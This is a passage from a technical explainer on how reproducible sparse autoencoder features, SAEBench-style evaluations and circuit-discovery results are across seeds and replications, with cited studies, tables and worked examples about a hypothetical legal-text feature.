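With the weights, the team can find the nearest neighbour of the legal direction and compare its similarity with the chance level. It should also keep a few of the next-best candidates, in case the feature has split. Running both SAEs on the same contracts, rulings and ordinary text then gives $r$ and $\rho$ for each candidate. Suppose the best candidate has a decoder similarity of 0.95, a $\rho$ of 0.80 and strengths of the same overall size as the original feature's. The layer error is then 0.48, so the team shouldn't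 assume that the two features are interchangeable, although either might still work for steering.

To test the claim that switching the feature off makes the model worse at continuing contracts, the team should switch off each feature in turn and compare how much worse the model gets on contracts and on other text. Li's output error would be too strict as the only criterion, because a match could fail it by changing the model's output on unrelated passages and still make the model worse at continuing contracts, just as the original did. The claim about contracts would then hold, but any claim that the effect is specific to contracts would be in doubt.

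If no candidate comes close, the feature may be missing because of the second team's recipe or just its random seed. The original recipe might also lose the feature when run with a different seed, which can be checked by matching the original SAE against one from such a run.

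## How much do two runs of the same recipe differ?

A missing feature counts against the original finding only if the original recipe would normally learn that feature again. To find out, the second team needs a seed baseline, which is how much two runs of one recipe differ when only the training seed changes. The two runs differ very little in reconstruction loss and L0 but can differ greatly in the features they learn.

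### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 learned features, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Under a strict matching rule, which checks both encoder and decoder directions, the two runs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 learned features, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

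They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), so some features must reappear reliably while others almost never do. The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

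Some features that failed to reappear still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A second team could therefore miss this feature just by changing the seed.

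*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures the overlap between runs in more detail, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 learned features and a k of 64. For every feature in one run, it counts how many of the other 95 runs have a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so two of these runs should share about three quarters of their features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

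The 42% and 75% figures could both be correct. The GPT-2 study used a smaller dictionary, a different model and the residual stream, and its matching rule ignored encoder directions. A team can't take either figure as the baseline for its own SAE.

### What changes the baseline

For TopK SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less when the dictionary was larger or k was higher, and agreed more after longer training. The GPT-2 experiments also found less agreement at higher k. They included other SAE designs, all with 16,384 features:

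| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

At a similar L0, the ReLU design was much more reproducible than TopK but reconstructed less well. A replication that replaced ReLU with TopK could therefore have a lower loss but share fewer features with its own reruns.

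In the main TopK setting, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. The share that almost always reappeared was still rising slowly.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. When the dictionary quadrupled to 65,536 features, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A baseline from one model or layer can therefore be badly wrong for another.

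Researchers also disagree about which SAE design is most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose and the later GPT-2 study both found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M. They tuned each design for consistency and scored the average similarity of all matched features. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average. This may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has tested all the designs under the same conditions.

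Both the GPT-2 study and Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the training data fixed. A second team will usually change both the data order and the starting weights, so even a faithful replication may agree with the original less than these baselines suggest. Public SAEs don't always help measure a baseline; for example, those in Gemma Scope all share one seed.

### Which features fail to reappear, and do they matter?

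Rare features are the least reproducible. For one TopK recipe on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that the average similarity between matched features was 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than about 27,000 per million. This fits the earlier point that missing a rare feature adds very little to the loss, so training only weakly favors learning it. But frequency doesn't reliably predict whether a particular feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose found many features unique to one run that were active more often than features shared by all nine runs.

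In GPT-2, the features that almost never reappeared mostly tracked the surface form of words. Among features with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for this group, compared with 11% for features that almost always reappeared. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical feature from the first group responded to words starting with "Tro", while a typical one from the second responded to "no longer" and similar expressions.

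*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* then tested how much each group mattered by switching off random sets of features. The sets of unstable features were four times as large as the sets of stable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often and tending to be weaker when they are. Switching off the unstable features lowered explained variance slightly and made GPT-2's predictions modestly worse. Switching off a quarter as many stable features did much more damage on both measures.

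This helps explain how two runs can reconstruct equally well with different features, since the features that differ contribute little to the average score. Some unstable features may still be important, because the test averaged over ordinary text. A feature for contracts would rarely be active in that text but could matter a lot on contracts.

Some unstable features also seem to be useful for reconstruction. The researchers built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE, but during training some of its features moved towards less reproducible directions.

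### How two runs can divide the same plane differently

Two runs can cover the same region of activation space and still have no matching features. Suppose that part of each activation lies in a plane, and that these parts are spread evenly in all directions. The first run learns three directions, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. The second learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two directions from either set, with no negative weights.

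Take the point (1.5, 0.866). The first run can write it as

$$2\cdot(1,\ 0) + 1\cdot(-0.5,\ 0.866)$$

and the second as

$$2\cdot(0.5,\ 0.866) + 1\cdot(0.5,\ -0.866)$$

Both reconstructions are exact, and both use two features with strengths of 2 and 1. Reconstruction loss, L0 and the L1 penalty therefore can't distinguish them. Yet every direction in one run is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.7 would count no shared features. (A real encoder could only approximate these strengths, but the symmetry means that neither run would have an advantage.)

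The result of an experiment on a single feature can depend on which run's set is used. Removing the first run's 0° feature from the activation leaves (−0.5, 0.866). Removing one of the second run's two active features leaves (0.5, −0.866) or (1, 1.73), depending on which one is removed. A claim about what one feature does could therefore fail to replicate with a different seed, even though a claim that this part of activation space carries some information could still hold.

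The GPT-2 researchers tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although different runs learned planes that were more alike than chance would predict.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. One run's unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than its stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable features' region described another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. But this region is much larger than a plane, with roughly 450–500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of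 a typical direction, so some overlap is unavoidable. The study presents the shared region as one mechanism for seed dependence, not as an explanation of every unstable feature.

### What would make the dictionary unique?

In the plane example, nothing in the data favours one set of directions over the other. Identifiability theory asks when the data do determine a single answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations under four conditions:

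- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation with very little error.
- The features that are active together point in sufficiently different directions, so that each sum can be taken apart in only one way.
- The data contain many different combinations of features. If two features always appeared together, no SAE could tell them apart.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary freely enough to reveal each feature's direction.

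The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use, described earlier, also states how many examples are enough. With $h$ features and $k$ active at once, the number is

$$n = k\binom{h}{k}^2$$

For the small synthetic test, with 16 features and 3 active, the condition requires 940,800 examples. For a dictionary of 16,384 features and a k of 64, it requires more than $10^{360}$, which no real dataset could provide. Fewer examples can still be enough, since the TopK SAEs recovered the features well from only 50,000 in the synthetic test.

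Real SAEs also fail to meet the other conditions. They often leave 10% or more of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how many true features a model has. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 learned features on data with 800 true ones, the average similarity between runs was only 0.60. Agreement was also lower when they used twice as many learned features as true ones.

Even if there is one best dictionary, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima where training can settle. The results of Nelson and colleagues on Pythia-160M fit this explanation. Of the four SAE designs they compared, the one with the lowest reconstruction error also had the least agreement between runs, which they attribute to the optimisation. On synthetic data, runs of the same design agreed almost perfectly.

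A stable dictionary also doesn't guarantee stable activations. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two different encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average decoder similarity of 0.81 between runs. But each SAE used 40 features per token, and on a typical token two runs had roughly 23 in common, only about 40% of the features active in either run.

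### The case that features are stable after all

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that models have a definite set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ atoms from a fixed list. They prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with enough variety, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once. They do not rule out larger dictionaries with the same sparsity.

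Their second result concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be how often atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all atoms after the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ features, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss will recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. This guarantee covers few features, though. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem promises.

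Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, and pairs of these SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and its directions mostly had no match across the collections.

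These results look hard to square with those of Paulo and Belrose, but Peng and colleagues also measured the seed baseline for Gemini:

| Learned features | Shared between two seeds | With a match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the fraction of features that appear with both seeds falls as the dictionary grows. The headline figure of 70% comes from small SAEs, which mostly contain common features. The 2,974 features that persisted from the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE would make up about 2% of the largest dictionary. So the features of a small SAE can be very stable even if most features of a large one are not.

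Peng and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match too. The models' inputs and outputs differed because Peng and colleagues used embeddings, which summarise whole texts, and Paulo and Belrose used activations for single tokens. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on a language model's residual stream.

The stability probably doesn't come from a shared starting point, which is the problem with Gemma Scope. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-feature SAE from another seed, 72.7% of its features had matches in all the larger SAEs, almost exactly the original figure.

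The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the results mean. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of features. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs with suitable sparsity to recover more and more of a real list. Their seed data fit both views, because as the dictionary grew, the number of shared features rose from 470 to 17,856 but the percentage shared fell. Both views imply that a replication should usually recover common features in small dictionaries but often won't recover rare features in large ones.

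Their table also shows why tests other than reruns need a baseline. At 32,768 features, only 54.5% of features survived a change of seed alone, so the 48.5% that survived in both larger SAEs is a smaller loss than it appears. The 26–59% overlap between SAEs trained on different text probably also includes a large seed effect.

### Why loss and features need different baselines

Li's vision-encoder experiments, with five seeds in each setting, show how differently the scores and the features respond to the seed:

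| Setting | Unexplained variance | L0 | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 0.104–0.105 | 552–554 | 20% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 0.096 | 221–225 | 52% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 0.045 | 76–77 | 79% |

At DINOv2's layer 6, unexplained variance differed by about 1% between seeds and L0 by less than half a percent, but four out of five matched pairs of features fell below the usual cut-off. Li's small training set may have made the features unusually hard to reproduce, but nobody could have detected the mismatch from the near-identical scores alone.

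This supports the earlier conclusion that the seed is very unlikely to have doubled the loss in the hypothetical replication. At layer 6, the increase from a doubling would be about 100 times the full range across five seeds. A failed run is still possible, but a single rerun would normally reveal it. The doubled L0 is equally unlikely to come from the seed. If the team has checked the measurements and found no problem, it should look for a difference in the recipe.

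Whether low feature overlap counts against a replication depends on how much two runs of the original recipe overlap. Suppose the second team's dictionary shares 38% of its features with the original. If two runs of the original recipe with different seeds share 42%, changing teams has reduced the overlap only slightly more than changing the seed does. If they share 75%, something other than the seed has probably changed the features.

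The team should measure this baseline on the same model and layer, with the same dictionary size and matching rule. If the original recipe is too incomplete to rerun, the team can run its own recipe with several seeds, though that baseline is less informative because the two recipes may not be equally stable. Several runs would also show how much the overlap varies, which the team needs to know to calculate a prediction interval.

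The legal feature needs its own baseline, because an average over the dictionary is a poor guide to any one feature. Suppose the team reruns the original recipe with ten new seeds and the feature appears in four of them. A faithful replication would then miss it an estimated 60% of the time, so its absence from the second team's SAE is weak evidence against the original claim. If the feature appears in all ten, the seed is a much less likely explanation for that absence.

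## Can downstream tests tell whether the difference matters?

Two SAEs trained with the same recipe can have many features that don't match, so a team that insists on recovering the same features will reject many faithful replications. The team could instead check whether the second SAE is as useful as the first for some task.

Reconstruction loss can't show whether the difference matters. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that if SAEs help researchers understand models, they should improve results on a real task where success is hard to fake.

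### How the main tests work

SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, has eight measures. They include reconstruction, the removal of dangerous biology knowledge, and a check for features with arbitrary gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that misses some S words.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. Researchers take texts with and without the concept, such as biographies of nurses and of other people, and average each feature's strength over each text. They pick the $k$ features whose averages differ most between the two groups, train a simple classifier on those features alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. (This $k$ is unrelated to the $k$ of a TopK SAE.) SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind, drawn from five datasets on professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

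Kantamneni and colleagues built a larger version with 113 datasets, on subjects from front-page headlines to logical entailment. SAEBench later added a variant that also tunes the classifier's settings on held-out data. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data. They picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAEs among the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. A good probing score can therefore show that one SAE is better than another without showing that either is worth using.

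**Automated interpretation** measures how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. One language model writes the description from example passages, and a second uses it to guess which of 14 new passages activate the feature. Ten of the 14 are random passages, so always answering "inactive" would usually score about 71%. SAEBench averages the accuracy over 1,000 randomly chosen features.

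**RAVEL** tests whether features can be used to change one fact in a model's answers without changing others. Researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, replace some of Paris's feature strengths with Tokyo's, and put the decoded result back into the model. They train a mask to select which features to copy. Ideally, the model then says Paris is in Japan but still says people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds (cause) and how often other facts stay the same (isolation). An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get 0 for cause and 1 for isolation.

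**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and test it on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

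Here $A$ is accuracy, and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 60% to 66% and the ideal classifier's accuracy is 90%, the score is 0.2.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers switch off the features most important for one class and compare how much accuracy each classifier loses. If the attorney classifier loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score for that class is 0.10. For both SCR and TPP, researchers choose how many features to switch off, usually between 2 and 500.

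### How much the score of one SAE varies

Chanin, who also helped build SAEBench, audited these five tests and the 113-dataset version of probing. Part of the audit scored a single Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation seed:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 |
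| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 |

Chanin calculates that comparing two SAEs scored once each requires a gap of about 0.012 on sparse probing at k = 5, but 0.086 on SCR with 500 features. Three other public SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama, showed a similar pattern.

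Chanin also compared new scores for one of these SAEs with the scores SAEBench's developers had published. The new TPP score with 10 features was 0.037, almost 50% higher than the published 0.025. The new SCR score with 500 features was 0.302, compared with the published 0.344. The weights were identical and both gaps were about the size of the test's noise, though they could be mistaken for failed replications. The other scores Chanin compared differed by less than 0.01.

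A replication also involves a new training run, and these figures don't include the variation between runs. Korznikov and colleagues report standard deviations over three seeds for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They were 0.025 for sparse probing at k = 5 and 0.049 for RAVEL, compared with 0.003 and 0.001 in Chanin's rescoring. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but a team that allows only for evaluation noise could easily mistake variation between runs for a real difference.

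### Tests that rank SAEs wrongly

A test can give repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at intervals. The probing, interpretation and RAVEL scores rose with training, but the TPP and SCR scores fell in all four SAEs when 50 or more features were switched off. With 10 features switched off, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A team using SCR could conclude that its SAE would have been better with less training.

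Chanin also compared the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with a perfect dictionary, which had 4,096 true directions and activated each at exactly the right strength. SCR with 10 features ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, SCR tended to give lower scores to SAEs that recovered the true directions better (a rank correlation of −0.64, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings). TPP scores with 10 features had essentially no correlation with recovery.

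One possible reason is that SCR switches off a fixed number of features. If a perfect dictionary represents gender with a single feature and the test removes ten, the other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. A poorer dictionary that spreads gender over ten features would lose less of it. The same effect could make scores fall during training, as concepts concentrate in fewer features.

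Sparse probing did better. At k = 16, its rank correlation with direction recovery was between 0.49 and 0.87 for tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to learn. But on the simplest tasks it barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones. Almost all of them had an accuracy above 99%, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real model, so Chanin couldn't check either against known features.

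These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues found separated concepts best on several tests, including SCR and TPP. But Matryoshka SAEs also led on RAVEL and sparse probing, so the case doesn't depend on the two unreliable tests.

### Most tests can't separate similar SAEs

A second team usually wants to compare two SAEs that are meant to be nearly the same. To see whether the tests could tell such SAEs apart, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, each with three training seeds. For each of 34 metrics, the audit split the variation in scores into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during training.

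Only seven metrics reliably separated the variants. Four were basic measures, such as squared error and the share of live features. The other three were the 113-dataset probing test at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL. For ordinary sparse probing at k = 5, the choice of variant accounted for 9% of the variation and the training seed for 64%. With SCR at 10 features, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

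The tests were more useful when the SAEs differed more. Different metrics tended to agree on the ranking across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 across the similar variants. A clear gap on a good test can be informative, but the lack of one may only mean that the test is too coarse. The exact percentages are uncertain because three seeds are few for splitting variation this way.

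### Some tests use only half of the SAE

Even the more reliable tests may leave out the part of the SAE that a claim depends on. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features and shuffled its decoder, so each feature was active on the same tokens but had another feature's direction. This reverses Li's earlier control, which kept the directions and shuffled the encoder. Chanin also made an untrained control with random weights throughout and a threshold chosen to match the original SAE's L0.

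| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

(Chanin used fewer tasks and features for some of these tests, so the scores are comparable only within the table.)

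Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretation because both use only the features' strengths, which come from the encoder. A replication could match the original on these tests even if every decoder direction were wrong. RAVEL decodes the edited strengths and puts the result back into the model, so it also depends on the decoder directions.

SCR also fell to zero, so it can detect a broken decoder even though it ranks working SAEs badly. TPP fell by 0.042, but this is weaker evidence because its score for the trained SAE had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three evaluations.

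The untrained control shows how high a meaningless score can be. Its probing accuracy was about 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing on a balanced task. Its interpretation score was 0.694, close to the 0.71 expected from a judge that always answers "inactive".

### SAEs with random parts can score well

Korznikov and colleagues used a stricter kind of control. They fixed or restricted one part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest normally, on 500 million tokens:

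- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder also learns directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In their main comparison for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for editing with RAVEL. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72.

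These baseline scores come from different SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder had the interpretability and editing scores, and the frozen decoder had the probing score. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
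| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder's RAVEL score is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from an edit that does nothing. The researchers also ran RAVEL on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, where both trained and frozen SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.54. These similar scores are weak evidence that random parts are good enough for editing, because even the trained SAEs barely beat doing nothing.

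Across all settings, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The other comparisons don't show that the SAEs perform equally well, because each SAE had only three seeds. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the results as a whole. The baselines still show that an SAE with random or partly random directions can score close to a fully trained one on a particular test.

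### Why equal scores don't mean equal dictionaries

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 to its starting point allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real concept can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with the concept by turning straight towards it.

Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds each turn one direction towards the same legal concept in this way. If their starting directions $u$ and $v$ and the concept $t$ are all perpendicular, the learned directions are

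$$d = 0.8u + 0.6t, \qquad d' = 0.8v + 0.6t$$

The two features have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual cut-off of 0.7. Both could help with an edit involving legal text, but a matching test would count them as different. RAVEL's trained mask can also combine many imperfect features, so a good RAVEL score doesn't require one clean direction for each concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. The downstream scores were less sensitive to the directions than reconstruction was.

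Another weakness of probing is that researchers use the labels to pick the best features from the whole dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues note that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The tests also use few of the features. At k = 5, SAEBench's 35 probing tasks use at most 175, and the 113-dataset version uses at most 565. In a dictionary of 65,536, more than 99% go unused, so a missing legal feature might not affect the score.

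### Why the two kinds of control differ

Chanin's untrained control scored far below the trained SAE, while some of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines came close. These results are compatible because the control had no training at all, whereas the frozen baselines were trained except for the restricted part. An SAE that has learned nothing should score about as well as the control, but training can raise the score to that of a frozen baseline even without freely learned directions or encoder weights.

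The two studies agree where their controls overlap. Probing uses only the encoder, so a frozen random encoder should do about as well as a fully random SAE. At k = 5 the scores were 0.731 and 0.744, although the studies used different SAEs and tasks. On RAVEL, the frozen encoder scored higher than the fully random SAE (0.641 versus 0.291), probably because a trained decoder can partly compensate for a random encoder.

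Another option is to randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on random and trained models had similarly interpretable features. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs for the trained version of Pythia-1B scored slightly higher on interpretability than those for the random version, and clearly higher on sparse probing. The two groups scored interpretability differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. An interpretability score alone is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

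Newer tests can include a control in the score. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the features of vision SAEs to human labels and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately to the image changes. Both tests separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, but an untrained SAE is a much easier control to beat than a frozen baseline.

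### Which tests can support which verdict

For a replication, the right test depends on whether the claim concerns when features are active, what their directions do, or how useful the SAE is overall:

| Result | Verdict it can support |
|---|---|
| Probing falls to the level of an untrained SAE | The encoder has probably failed to learn useful features |
| Probing matches the original, but RAVEL is far lower | The features may be active at the right times but have faulty directions |
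| 113-dataset probing or RAVEL differs by more than reruns of each recipe do | One SAE is better for the tasks in that test |
| Those scores agree within a margin chosen in advance | The SAEs are similarly useful for those tasks, but may have different features |
| Interpretation scores agree | Descriptions predict the features' activity about equally well, but the features may have different meanings |
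| Only SCR or TPP differs | Neither SAE is clearly better |

L0 can distort any of these comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better classifiers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores depended strongly on L0. The second team should therefore match L0 here too, or a worse recipe could get a better probing score because of its L0.

The legal feature needs its own tests because a benchmark average is poor evidence about any single feature. The team could collect labelled contracts and ordinary documents, then run a probe with k = 1 to check whether the feature detects legal text. If the original SAE scores 0.92, the second scores 0.91, and reruns of each recipe vary by 0.02, the second SAE detects legal text about as well as the original. But if a frozen-decoder baseline scores 0.90, the result is weak evidence that either SAE has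 learned a special direction for legal text. If a classifier trained directly on the activations scores 0.97, it is a better tool for finding contracts than either SAE.

None of those scores is evidence for or against the claim that switching the feature off makes the model worse at continuing contracts. To test that claim, the team still needs the switching-off test described earlier, with the frozen baseline as an added control.

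## How stable are circuits and other interpretability results?

Switching off a feature tests one part of a model. Researchers can extend this kind of test to the whole network to look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a particular task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. A connection, or edge, links two components when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 possible edges, and a published circuit may contain only a few dozen.

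### How researchers find and score a circuit

To find the circuit for subject-verb agreement, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use pairs of prompts like "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". One prompt is called clean and the other corrupted. To test an edge, researchers run the clean prompt but replace what travels along that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. This is activation patching. If the model now leans towards a plural verb, the edge was carrying information about number. The edge's importance on one pair of prompts is

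$$S(e) = Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{clean}}$$

where $Y$ is an output measure, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural ones. Researchers average $S$ over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest effects.

Patching every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and a popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several points between the two prompts. Another method, ACDC, tries removing edges one by one and leaves out those that barely affect the output.

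To score a circuit, researchers let its edges respond to the clean prompt and hold all other edges at their corrupted values. Faithfulness is the share of the model's response that the circuit reproduces:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the full model moves from −0.6 to 0.6 and the circuit reaches 0.48, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.08/1.2, or 0.9. A simpler score is circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. Researchers compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

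As with SAEs, two teams can get different scores from the same circuit. Some teams keep only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Faithfulness can also be extremely large on single prompts. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit whose distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but about 80 with more edges. Such extremes came mostly from prompts that barely changed the model's output, which made the denominator close to zero. If the model's output moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, faithfulness is 5, even though the outputs differ by only 0.04.

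### How much circuits change between analyses

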